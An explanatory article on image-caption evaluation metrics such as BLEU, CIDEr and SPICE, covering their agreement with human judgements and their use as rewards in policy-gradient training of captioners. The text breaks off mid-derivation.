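# Image caption evaluation metrics and their use as reward functions

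## How captions are scored and how the scores are checked against people

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence that describes a photograph. A captioner is a computer system that does this, producing the sentence word by word. An image caption metric is a formula or trained model that scores the sentence, and its designers want the score to agree with the opinion of a person who reads the sentence next to the picture. Researchers use metrics to compare captioners. Since 2015 they have also used them as rewards, training captioners to write captions that score higher. A metric needs to be much more reliable as a reward than as a way to compare captioners, because this kind of training tends to widen any gap between a caption's score and its quality.

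Much of the work uses one collection of photographs, Microsoft's Common Objects in Context, or COCO. Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) gathered more than a million captions for it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the writers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. Most images have captions from five people.

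A reference-based metric scores a caption under test, called a candidate caption, by comparing it with reference captions that people have written for the same image. The documentation page for PyTorch's *CocoCaptions* uses a training image of a plane and a mountain as its example. Five writers each wrote a reference caption for it: "A plane emitting smoke stream flying over a mountain."; "A plane darts across a bright blue sky behind a mountain covered in snow"; "A plane leaves a contrail above the snowy mountain top."; "A mountain that has a plane flying overheard [sic] in the distance."; and, with no mention of the plane, "A mountain view with a plume of smoke in the background".

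The obvious way to judge a candidate caption is to ask people. González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, call this perhaps the perfect method but set it aside as too slow and expensive. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, add that human studies are hard to reproduce. In the captioning contest that COCO's organisers held in 2015, 17 sets of captions for 1,000 images, with five questions and three answers to each question, came to 255,000 judgements. A team that changes its captioner every day cannot afford to repeat a study of that size after each change.

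### Four ways to compare words

Four reference-based metrics were standard by 2015. BLEU and METEOR came from machine translation and ROUGE-L from text summarisation, while Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr for captions. All four compare the candidate's words with those of the references, and none uses the image. Two invented candidates for the plane photograph will show how the metrics work. "A plane flying over a mountain" is accurate, and "A kite flying over a beach" is wrong.

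BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4) that also occur in the references. The references contain all six of the accurate caption's single words, all five of its two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and one of its three four-word runs. A clipping rule limits the credit for a repeated n-gram to the number of times it occurs in any single reference, so a caption like "the the the" gains little. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, here 0.71. Precision alone would favour very short captions, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, $e^{1-r/c}$, whenever the candidate's length c does not exceed the reference length r. The accurate caption has six words and the reference closest in length has nine, so the penalty is 0.61 and the score is 0.43.

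The wrong caption shares four of its six words with the references, including the three-word run "flying over a". But it shares no run of four words, so its BLEU score is zero, because BLEU takes a geometric mean and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Many decent captions also score zero for this reason. BLEU works better on a whole collection, where it adds up the matches over all the captions before taking the mean. Chen and colleagues note that it performs poorly on single sentences.

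ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. All six words of the accurate caption occur in order in the first reference, which has nine words. Precision is therefore 6/6, and recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, is 6/9. ROUGE-L is a weighted average of the two that gives more weight to recall. With the weights of the COCO evaluation server, the accurate caption scores 0.77. The wrong one scores 0.51 because it shares "a", "flying", "over" and "a" with the reference, in that order.

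METEOR matches words in the candidate caption one to one with words in a reference caption. It accepts exact matches, words with the same stem, paraphrases, and synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so "airplane" can match "plane". From the matched words it computes a precision P and a recall R and combines them as $PR/(\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R)$, where α sets the balance between them. It then applies a penalty that grows with the number of separate chunks the matched words form, so scrambled word order lowers the score. If there are several references, METEOR keeps only the score against the best-matching one.

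CIDEr starts from a different idea, that a good caption resembles what most people would write. It therefore compares the candidate with every reference and takes the average. It also gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones, on the ground that a word found in the captions of every image says little about any of them. After reducing words to their stems, it gives each n-gram k in a sentence s the weight

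$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, $|I|$ is the number of images in the collection and $|I_k|$ is the number of images with at least one reference that contains the n-gram. This is tf-idf weighting (term frequency times inverse document frequency), an old tool of text search. The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector $g^n(s)$. For a candidate c and references $s_1,\dots,s_m$, CIDEr averages the cosine of the angle between the vectors, first over the references and then over the four lengths:

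$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

This example uses only single words and the first reference. It assumes that "a" occurs in the references of every image, "over" in those of one image in ten, and each of the other words in those of one image in a hundred. With logarithms to base 10, the rarity weights are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The cosine cancels both the base and sentence length. The reference has six words of weight 2 and one of weight 1, so its vector has length √25 = 5. Both candidates have three words of weight 2 and one of weight 1, so their vectors have length √13, or about 3.61. The accurate caption shares "plane", "flying", "over" and "mountain" with the reference, and its cosine is 13/(5 × 3.61) = 0.72. The wrong caption shares only two words with nonzero weight, "flying"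 and "over", and its cosine is 5/(5 × 3.61) = 0.28. The wrong caption's score is less than two fifths of the accurate one's, compared with two thirds under plain word precision.

The averaging has a cost. Against the fifth reference, the one without a plane, the accurate caption matches on "mountain" alone, and its average falls for mentioning something that one writer in five left out. (The COCO server runs a variant, CIDEr-D, with some added defences against gaming.)

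### What word overlap misses

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) argued against all four metrics using two pairs of real COCO captions in *SPICE*, the paper that introduced a rival metric based on the facts a caption states. In one pair, the first caption is "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court." The second, written by another person about a very different photograph, is "A giraffe standing on top of a green field." Both contain the five words "standing on top of a". With the girl caption as the only reference, the giraffe caption gets a BLEU-4 of 0.42, almost the same as the accurate plane caption above. Word overlap therefore doesn't guarantee shared meaning.

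Captions can also mean nearly the same thing without sharing any words. Two people who saw the same image of a kitchen wrote "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". CIDEr reduces the credit for shared common words such as "on", "of" and "a", and METEOR can match synonyms such as "veggies" and "vegetables", but both help only a little. More references help with differences in wording, because at least one of forty writers will probably have said "pan". That is why COCO's organisers collected 40 references each for 5,000 of the test images.

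Examples like these show that a metric can fail, but not how often. Measuring how often it fails requires a large number of captions that people have already judged.

### The human judgements

One set of 255,000 judgements comes from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge. It covers fifteen competing captioners, a set of human captions and a set of random captions. The judges answered five questions (M1 to M5). *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), whose captioner shared first place, reports the results for the five leading machine entries and the human captions.

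| Question | Human captions | Best score among the five leading captioners |
|---|---|---|
| M1: share of captions judged as good as or better than a person's | 0.638 | 0.273 |
| M2: share that pass for human writing | 0.675 | 0.322 |
| M3: correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.836 | 4.149 |
| M4: amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 3.428 | 2.832 |
| M5: share similar to a human description | 0.352 | 0.234 |

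M1 and M2 decided the winners. On every question the people came out well ahead.

Flickr8K-Expert is smaller and more carefully annotated. Each of its 5,822 image-caption pairs has ratings from three experts, drawn from a larger pool of native speakers, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). People wrote all the captions, usually for a different image, and a retrieval program matched them to the images. The set therefore tests whether a metric can detect a fluent caption paired with the wrong image. It contains none of the clumsy or garbled sentences that captioning models produce.

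The Composite set contains both human and machine captions. Aditya, Yang and colleagues (2015) collected its ratings for *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning*, to compare their captioner with an existing one. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate captions from 1 to 5 for relevance and thoroughness on images from COCO and two Flickr collections. Later researchers reused the ratings, and Anderson and colleagues included 11,985 of them in their tests. On COCO images, the human captions averaged 4.71 for relevance, and those of the two captioners averaged 2.69 and 2.14. Each image-caption pair has only one rating, so the set can't show how much raters agree.

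For PASCAL-50S, Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions for each of 1,000 images. Workers judged which of two candidate captions was more similar to a reference caption, without seeing the image. They compared each of the 4,000 candidate pairs with 48 references, with three workers making each comparison, and the candidate that won more comparisons won the pair. With all 48 references, CIDEr picked the winner 84 percent of the time. It was right on 99.7 percent of the easy pairs, in which one candidate described a different image, but on only 72.2 percent of pairs of machine captions. With five references, the usual number, Anderson and colleagues found that METEOR picked the winner slightly more often than CIDEr, 80.8 percent of the time compared with 78.9 percent.

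Vedantam and colleagues acknowledged that this question measures how closely a caption resembles human writing, and that people often prefer something else. When they showed workers the image and asked which caption was better, the workers often chose the longer one.

### Agreement between captioners and between captions

Researchers can compare a metric with such judgements in two ways. The first, system-level correlation, compares scores for whole captioners. Researchers average the metric's scores and the human scores over many images for each captioner, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of averages. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Anderson and colleagues chose it over a rank-based coefficient because, with only a few captioners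 whose scores are close together, a tiny change in score can swap two ranks.

Caption-level correlation compares metric scores with human judgments of individual captions, usually using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of caption pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a rater ranks four captions of the plane photograph, best first: "A plane flying over a mountain", "A plane in the sky", "A snowy mountain", "A kite flying over a beach". ROUGE-L gives them 0.77, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.51, which moves the kite caption up to second place. ROUGE-L agrees with the rater on four of the six pairs and disagrees on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

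Anderson and colleagues obtained unimpressive results for the older metrics. The system-level column uses question M1 and covers the fifteen captioners and the human captions.

| Metric | Pearson, COCO challenge (M1) | Kendall's tau, Flickr8K-Expert | Kendall's tau, Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
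| One person against another | – | 0.73 | – |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.44 means that CIDEr orders about 72% of pairs the same way the experts do, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 86% for another expert. The system-level figures are calculated from sixteen data points, and CIDEr's 0.43 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

It is also far below the 0.98 that Vedantam and colleagues reported for CIDEr at system level. They compared five older captioners, included no human captions, and asked people how similar each caption was to the references. A metric's correlation with human judgments depends on what people are asked and which captioners are compared, and it can fall sharply when either changes.

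Ratings from 1 to 4 produce many ties, which two common versions of the coefficient, tau-b and tau-c, treat differently. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.349 for CIDEr on Composite with tau-b and 0.377 with tau-c. It also reports about 0.31 for BLEU on Flickr8K-Expert with either version, more than double the BLEU-4 figure in the table. The treatment of ties cannot explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably computed BLEU differently.

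These judgement sets are still in use. Hirano and colleagues tested their metric on Composite and Flickr8K-Expert, and *Rigel* (2026) lists both among the standard sets. But the machine captions in them come from captioners of 2015 or earlier, and *BEiTScore* (2026) argues that such benchmarks mostly test how well a fairly short caption matches an image overall. Hirano and colleagues have since collected 333,000 new judgements on about 75,000 images. They note that even the best current metrics agree with people less well than people agree with each other.

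### Where the human captions ranked in 2015

For the challenge, COCO's organisers collected one extra human caption for every test image and scored these captions as another competitor's entry. The judges put them far ahead of every machine. On the 1,000 images that Anderson and colleagues used, however, the human captions ranked fourth by METEOR and seventh by CIDEr. The choice of images does not explain these low ranks, because Vinyals and colleagues found similar ones in the official results with 40 references per image: third by METEOR, sixth by CIDEr, eleventh by ROUGE and thirteenth of sixteen by BLEU-4. The metrics correlated strongly with one another, at 0.87 or more with CIDEr, and their rankings differed mainly in where they placed the human captions.

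The human point accounts for a good part of the poor system-level figures. It lies far above the other fifteen points on M1, and a single distant point has a large effect on a Pearson correlation. A metric that puts it in the middle of the field will have a low correlation even if it orders the machines sensibly.

It is harder to establish why the human captions scored so low. Detail seems to be part of the reason. The judges found more detail in the human captions, and across the sixteen entries BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.63 with the amount of detail. A detail that the reference writers did not mention matches nothing and lowers the share of the caption's word sequences that match. Chen and colleagues found that nearly everyone who sees an elephant writes "elephant", whereas writers use a word like "bright" inconsistently. The captioning systems kept to familiar phrases. Even after tuning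 for the contest, 60 percent of the captions from Vinyals and colleagues' system repeated a training caption word for word, and a new set of references is likely to contain such stock wording.

The organisers ranked the teams on the leaderboard by CIDEr. With five references per image, the top entry scored 0.943 and the human captions scored 0.854. However, the judges rated even the best system's captions as equal to or better than a person's only 27 percent of the time.

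## SPICE: comparing captions by the facts they state

Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE (Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation), the only metric in their comparison that ranked the human captions first in the 2015 challenge. Like the four older metrics, it is reference-based and does not use the image. It differs from them by comparing the facts that captions state, regardless of wording. The idea is that a person who reads "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" beside a photograph checks whether there is a girl, whether she is young, whether she is standing and so on, and accepts the caption if the photograph supports each claim.

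Machine translation already had metrics based on meaning, which start from the verb and identify who did what to whom. Anderson and colleagues thought these a poor fit for captions because many, such as "a very tall building with a train sitting next to it", have no informative verb, so they designed SPICE to start from the nouns.

### From a sentence to a scene graph

SPICE turns each caption into a scene graph, a structure that lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It begins with a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In the girl caption, the parser links "young" to "girl" as an adjective. Hand-written rules then convert the resulting tree of links into a scene graph. Most of these rules come from *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval* (Schuster,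 Krishna and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a parser for searching collections of photographs.

Their parser cleans up the tree in three steps before it extracts anything:

1. It rearranges phrases such as "both of the men", where grammar makes "both" the main word, so that "men" becomes the main word.
2. It resolves pronouns, so that in "a bed with a pillow on it" the pillow is on the bed. On 200 descriptions containing pronouns, this step was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for a system designed for whole documents.
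3. It copies plural nouns. "Three men" becomes three separate man nodes, each with its own copy of whatever the sentence says about the men.

Nine patterns then pick out the objects, attributes and relations. They cover adjectives, subjects with their verbs and objects, statements with "is", prepositional phrases, possessives, passives and clauses that modify a noun. The parser also reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "women" becomes "woman". Anderson and colleagues added a rule that makes every noun an object, even when it has no attributes or relations in the caption.

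SPICE also drops the copying of plurals, keeping a single "woman" node and storing the number as an attribute, "two". Separate nodes are useful in image search, where each one has to correspond to a region of the picture, but in a metric they would count one mistake several times. If the references mention two women sitting at a table and the candidate mentions three, copying would give the candidate an extra woman and an extra relation to the table. With the number stored as an attribute, the candidate has only one wrong fact. The drawback is that SPICE can't tell which attributes belong to which woman, so a standing woman in red and a seated woman in blue produce the same graph as a standing woman in blue and a seated woman in red.

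When there are several references, SPICE parses each one and merges the results into a single graph, joining objects whose names are synonyms. One image in the SPICE paper shows two women in a shop. All five caption writers mention the women, four mention a table, two mention a small store, and only one says that the table is white. The merged graph gives each of these facts equal weight, whereas CIDEr averages over references and so favours what most people wrote.

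### From the graph to a score

SPICE then breaks each graph into a set of tuples, with one element for an object, two for an attribute and three for a relation. The girl caption yields six:

- (girl)
- (court)
- (girl, young)
- (girl, standing)
- (court, tennis)
- (girl, on top of, court)

Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or if WordNet lists them as synonyms. Precision P is the share of the candidate's tuples that match a tuple in the merged reference graph, and recall R is the share of the reference tuples that the candidate matches. SPICE is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. If the candidate has $n_c$ tuples, the references have $n_S$, and m of them match, then

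$$\mathrm{SPICE}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{n_c+n_S}$$

Here are three invented candidates, parsed by hand and scored with the girl caption as the only reference.

| Candidate | Tuples | Matches | Precision | Recall | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl on top of a court | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A young girl standing on top of a tennis court with two dogs | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
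| A young boy standing on top of a tennis court | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The third caption has one wrong word but loses four of its six tuples, because every tuple about the boy is attached to the wrong object. SPICE gives no credit for a partly correct tuple. Anderson and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve no credit when they connect the wrong things. Under this rule, the caption about the giraffe on the green field gets a SPICE score of zero because it shares no complete tuple with the girl caption.

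The second caption scores higher than the short, accurate one even though it mentions two dogs that aren't there. The dogs add three false tuples (the dogs, their number and their relation to the rest of the scene), but the caption also covers everything in the reference, and F1 weights coverage and accuracy equally.

### Agreement with people

The main evidence for SPICE is that its scores for whole captioning systems agree with human judgments. Anderson and colleagues fixed the method before the challenge organisers ran the code on the hidden test captions, so they could not have tuned it to the answers. These are the Pearson correlations with human judgments across the fifteen systems and the human captions.

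| Question | SPICE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: as good as or better than a person's caption | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| M2: passes for human writing | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| M3: correctness | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| M4: amount of detail | 0.46 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| M5: similar to a human description | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

SPICE was also the only metric to identify the five best machine entries. Matching synonyms contributed little, since the M1 figure was still 0.84 without WordNet. The older metrics were close behind SPICE on correctness. SPICE's lead was largest on the overall questions and on detail, although its figure of 0.46 for detail was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

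SPICE's lead over CIDEr nearly disappears on single captions. On Flickr8K-Expert, Kendall's tau with human judgments is 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr, compared with 0.73 between one person and another. On the Composite set, it is 0.39 for SPICE and 0.36 for CIDEr.

On PASCAL-50S, with five references, SPICE matched human judgments on 78.8 percent of pairs, about as often as CIDEr and slightly less often than METEOR. It did best on pairs of machine captions, with 68.2 percent against METEOR's 66.8. When one caption was human and the other machine-made, it fell well behind METEOR, with 87.5 percent against 94.2. This is surprising because SPICE is best known for ranking the human captions first. The test counted ties as correct, which probably helped SPICE, since short captions have few tuples and often tie.

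### What averaging does, and what fifteen captioners can establish

SPICE is mediocre at scoring single captions but good at ranking captioners. Part of this gap arises because Kendall's tau and Pearson correlation use different scales. For normally distributed scores without ties, a tau of 0.45 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.65. Averaging each captioner's scores over many captions accounts for much of the rest.

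Suppose one captioner's true average SPICE score is 0.01 higher than another's, and scores on single captions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The better captioner scores higher on any one image only about 53 percent of the time. Over 1,000 images, the random errors mostly cancel, and its average is higher about 99 percent of the time.

Averaging scores over many images does not remove errors that consistently favour the same captioner. BLEU, for example, penalises unusual details, which still lowers the score of human captions when it is averaged over a thousand images. METEOR is almost as good as SPICE at judging single captions but much worse at comparing captioners. The most likely explanation is that SPICE makes nearly as many mistakes, but fewer of them consistently favour the same captioner. This comparison is loose because the two tests use different captions and different questions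 for the human judges.

The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on only sixteen data points. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval around SPICE's 0.88 runs from 0.68 to 0.96, and the one around CIDEr's 0.43 runs from −0.08 to 0.76. These intervals overlap, but the difference can still be significant because both metrics scored the same entries. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) recommends the Williams test for such cases, which accounts for how strongly the two metrics correlate with each other. The gap between 0.88 and 0.43 is significant at the 5 percent level under that test, whatever the correlation between SPICE and CIDEr.

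So SPICE's lead over CIDEr is probably real, but the test assumes roughly normal data, and a good part of the lead comes from correctly placing one outlier, the human captions. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2018) and *LCEval* (2020) repeated the comparison with even fewer data points, using the twelve teams with captions for COCO's validation images.

All fifteen captioners also dated from 2015, before SPICE existed, so none had been trained to score well on it. Their results don't show how SPICE ranks captioners that have been trained to do so.

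### Colours, counts and sizes

Because SPICE counts matching tuples, it can be split by subject. Anderson and colleagues used word lists to pick out the attributes that name a colour, a size or a number from one to ten, and computed a separate F1 for each. The table gives a selection of the entries.

| Tuples scored | Human captions | MSR | Google | Berkeley LRCN | Brno University | Random captions |
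|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| Objects | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.029 |
| Relations | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Attributes | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Colour | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| Count | 0.095 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Size | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.000 |

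The captioners from Microsoft Research (MSR) and Google both beat the human captions on colour. MSR's had detectors trained specifically for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On counting, the best machine score was about a third of the human score, and seven of the fifteen captioners scored below the random captions. Brno University came eleventh on total score but second among the machines on counting and first on size.

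A captioner that never writes a number scores zero for counting even if it can count, so the score reflects both its ability to count and its tendency to mention numbers. Relation scores are very low even for people, which suggests that two people looking at the same scene seldom describe the same relation in the same words.

The totals are also low, mostly because each image had 40 references. If their merged graph held 150 tuples, a caption with six tuples, all correct, would score only 2 × 6/(6 + 150), or 0.077.

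### Gameability

Under the heading "Gameability", Anderson and colleagues say that algorithms optimised for a metric can score highly without matching the human judgement it is meant to capture. With SPICE, they warn, a caption could get the objects, attributes and relations right but be ungrammatical. SPICE "neglects fluency", they write, and assumes that captions are well formed. Where that assumption fails, they suggest adding a measure of fluency, such as how improbable each word is under a language model. They left one out by default to keep the score simple and easy to interpret.

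Another weakness of SPICE is that its F1 score can reward guessing. Suppose a captioner adds one more tuple to a caption, with probability p that it matches something in the references. The expected score becomes $2(m+p)/(n_c+n_S+1)$, which is higher than before whenever p is greater than $m/(n_c+n_S)$, or half the current score. A caption that scores 0.06, typical of the machines in the 2015 challenge, therefore gains on average from any extra claim with more than a 3 percent chance of being in the references. The incentive to guess grows with the number of references.

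SPICE does not penalise repetition, because tuples form a set. A caption that states three times that the girl is on the court has the same graph as one that states it once. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SPICE gives high scores to long sentences with repeated clauses, and captioners trained to maximise SPICE learned to produce such sentences.

### Parser errors and soft matching

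SPICE can only compare the facts that its parser finds. Schuster and colleagues reported errors in their parser. It did not infer that "a woman in black" is wearing black clothes, and it parsed "a dress with polka dots" as a dress related to several separate dot objects. Some errors came from the grammatical parse.

*FACTUAL* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) reports more errors by the SPICE parser. In a caption about tennis balls resting on a racket, the parser made "rest" an attribute of the racket. It also treats the leaves in "without leaves" as objects in the scene. Three students checked a sample of the parser's graphs and judged 49 percent complete and 57 percent correct.

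Li and colleagues had annotators write new graphs for 40,369 captions, following strict definitions, and trained a language model on them. The resulting parser, also called FACTUAL, scored 92 percent for completeness and 93 percent for correctness. They also replaced SPICE's all-or-nothing matching with SoftSPICE, which uses a sentence-embedding model to convert each tuple into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. SoftSPICE finds the most similar reference tuple for each candidate tuple and averages these similarities. They tested the parser and SoftSPICE separately and together on Flickr8K and on FOIL, which pairs correct captions with copies in which one word is wrong.

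| Parser | Matching | Kendall's tau, Flickr8K | Correct caption chosen, FOIL, one reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE's own | original | 0.448 | 76.3% |
| FACTUAL | original | 0.451 | 76.7% |
| SPICE's own | soft | 0.519 | 78.5% |
| FACTUAL | soft | 0.534 | 85.7% |

A far more accurate parser barely changed SPICE. One possible reason is that a parser that makes the same mistake in the candidate and the references still produces a match. Soft matching helped much more on Flickr8K. On FOIL, about a third of the pairs tied because the original matching allows so few different scores. Once soft matching broke the ties, the better parser also made a clear difference.

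These results favor giving partial credit, at least for judging single captions. But SoftSPICE, as Li and colleagues define it, only checks whether the candidate's claims resemble something in the references. It has no recall term, so the caption "A girl" would get a perfect score against the tennis reference.

A bad parser can still lower SPICE's correlation with human judgments. *Scene Graph Parsing as Dependency Parsing* (2018) describes a trained parser that retrieved images better than Schuster and colleagues' parser. When Li and colleagues ran SPICE with a newer parser trained on the same kind of graphs, SPICE's tau on Flickr8K fell to 0.335. *JaSPICE* (2023) extends the method beyond English by building similar graphs from Japanese captions.

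### Descriptions a paragraph long

By 2024 vision-language models were writing whole paragraphs about an image, and metrics for single sentences no longer suited their output. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption*, adapted the SPICE approach in a metric called CAPTURE. It splits a description into sentences, parses each with the FACTUAL parser and merges the results. It uses a list of 317 words to remove abstract nouns such as "foreground", which the parser mistakes for objects. CAPTURE then looks for exact matches, then for synonyms, and gives the remaining items partial credit for similar meaning. It computes separate F1 scores for objects, attributes and relations and combines them with weights of 5, 5 and 2.

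People scored three machine-written descriptions for each of 100 images. CAPTURE agreed with their scores better than SPICE did, with an average tau within each image of 0.61 against 0.38. On a larger set of 4,870 images, GPT-4 scored the descriptions by comparing them with references that were also machine-written. CAPTURE's tau there was 0.57 and SPICE's was 0.56, so only the 100 images show a large gain over SPICE.

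*SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that CAPTURE matches attributes without regard to the objects they describe, so a red car beside a blue house can match a blue car beside a red house. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of both CAPTURE and SPICE, but it is only partly fair to SPICE, whose tuples keep "red" attached to "car". SPICE mixes up attributes only between objects with the same name, such as two women or three men, though this happens often in crowded scenes.

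Long descriptions are also harder to parse, because they may refer to "a woman" in one sentence and "she" in the next. In *DiscoSG*, Lin, Teng and colleagues (2025) had experts draw graphs for 400 descriptions averaging nine sentences, and used 100 of them to test parsers. The original SPICE parser, run sentence by sentence, scored 17.0 out of 100 for agreement with the experts' graphs, and FACTUAL scored 49.4. Their own parser starts with FACTUAL's merged graph, then deletes wrong tuples and adds missing ones. They used two versions of it for scoring captions, and the larger one scored 66.2.

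Once again, the metric improved much less than the parser did. Replacing FACTUAL with the new parser raised SPICE's tau from 0.41 to 0.42 on Dong and colleagues' larger set. A weaker version of the new parser, which scored only 52.1 on the experts' graphs, gave SPICE the same tau to two decimal places. On CapArena, a set of human choices between descriptions by 14 vision-language models, SPICE's tau for ranking the models rose from 0.36 to 0.41, but ranking them by the length of their descriptions gave 0.58.

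Length is a poor guide to accuracy, however. Lin and colleagues also built 200 pairs in which one description contains a subtle false claim and the other corrects it. SPICE scored the corrected version higher in 86.5 percent of pairs, while ranking by length favored it in 2 percent. SPICE can still catch false claims in long descriptions, but people's preferences depend only partly on whether the claims are true.

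Another way to reduce parsing errors is to have people build the reference graph, so that only the caption being scored needs parsing. Anderson and colleagues suggested in 2016 that SPICE could score captions against such graphs, without reference captions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024) uses graphs made by annotators, who record the objects in each image, their attributes and the relations between them. The benchmark scores a description by how well it covers each of the three.

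PoSh, Ananthram and colleagues' metric, keeps the parser but uses a judge model for the matching. It builds one graph of the candidate and one of the reference, using labels such as "woman in white" to distinguish people with the same name. It turns every object, attribute and relation into a question. The judge, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, rates from 1 to 5 how fully the other text contains each item. Candidate items missing from the reference count as mistakes, and reference items missing from the candidate count as omissions. Because the judge reads the other text directly, a reference that mentions a "trio" can match a candidate that describes three people one by one.

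Ananthram and colleagues tested PoSh on descriptions of artworks that art history students had compared in pairs. Its Spearman correlation (a rank correlation) with the students' judgements of overall quality was 0.60, against 0.46 for SPICE and 0.45 for CAPTURE. On CapArena, PoSh was better at ranking models than at judging individual descriptions, as SPICE had been in 2015. Its ranking of the 14 models correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with 0.71 for description length and 0.28 for SPICE. On single pairs of descriptions, its scores matched human preferences 59.2 percent of the time, while choosing the longer description did almost as well, at 58.7 percent.

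## Training captioners on their own test score

In 2015 the usual way to train a captioner was likelihood training. The captioner sees an image and the opening words of a reference caption, and it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the captioner's parameters θ, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the word the person actually wrote becomes more probable. For a reference caption with words $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_T$, the quantity to minimise is

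$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w^*_t\mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1},\text{image})$$

This formula contains no caption metric, although researchers then judged the trained captioner by its BLEU or CIDEr score. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a second mismatch between training and use. In training, the captioner predicts each word from the preceding words of a human-written caption, but in use it continues from its own words. One odd word early in the caption creates a situation that did not occur in training, which leads to further mistakes.

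Training on the metric itself would remove both mismatches, but ordinary gradient descent can't do it. It needs to know how the score changes when a parameter changes slightly, and a metric scores finished words. After a slight change, the captioner nearly always writes the same caption and gets the same score. Occasionally a word changes, such as "kite" to "plane", and the score jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for updating the parameters.

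### Learning from sampled captions

Policy gradient methods get round this by making the captioner write at random. It draws each word according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. The score of any single caption still jumps, but the average score over all the captions it might write changes smoothly, because the probabilities do. Write $p_\theta(w)$ for the probability of the whole caption w and $r(w)$ for its reward, which here is its score on the metric. The average is

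$$J(\theta)=\sum_w p_\theta(w)\,r(w)$$

Only the probabilities depend on θ. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_w r(w)\,\nabla p_\theta(w)=\sum_w p_\theta(w)\,r(w)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(w)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It doesn't require differentiating the metric. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ captions of ten words, which is too many to sum over, but the sum is an average, so it can be estimated from a sample. In practice, the captioner often generates one random caption per image, and training raises that caption's probability in proportion to its score.

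One caption makes for a noisy estimate. CIDEr is never negative, so training makes every sampled caption more probable, including the bad ones, and good captions win only because they get a harder push. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that captions scoring below b become less probable. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled caption, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities always add up to 1:

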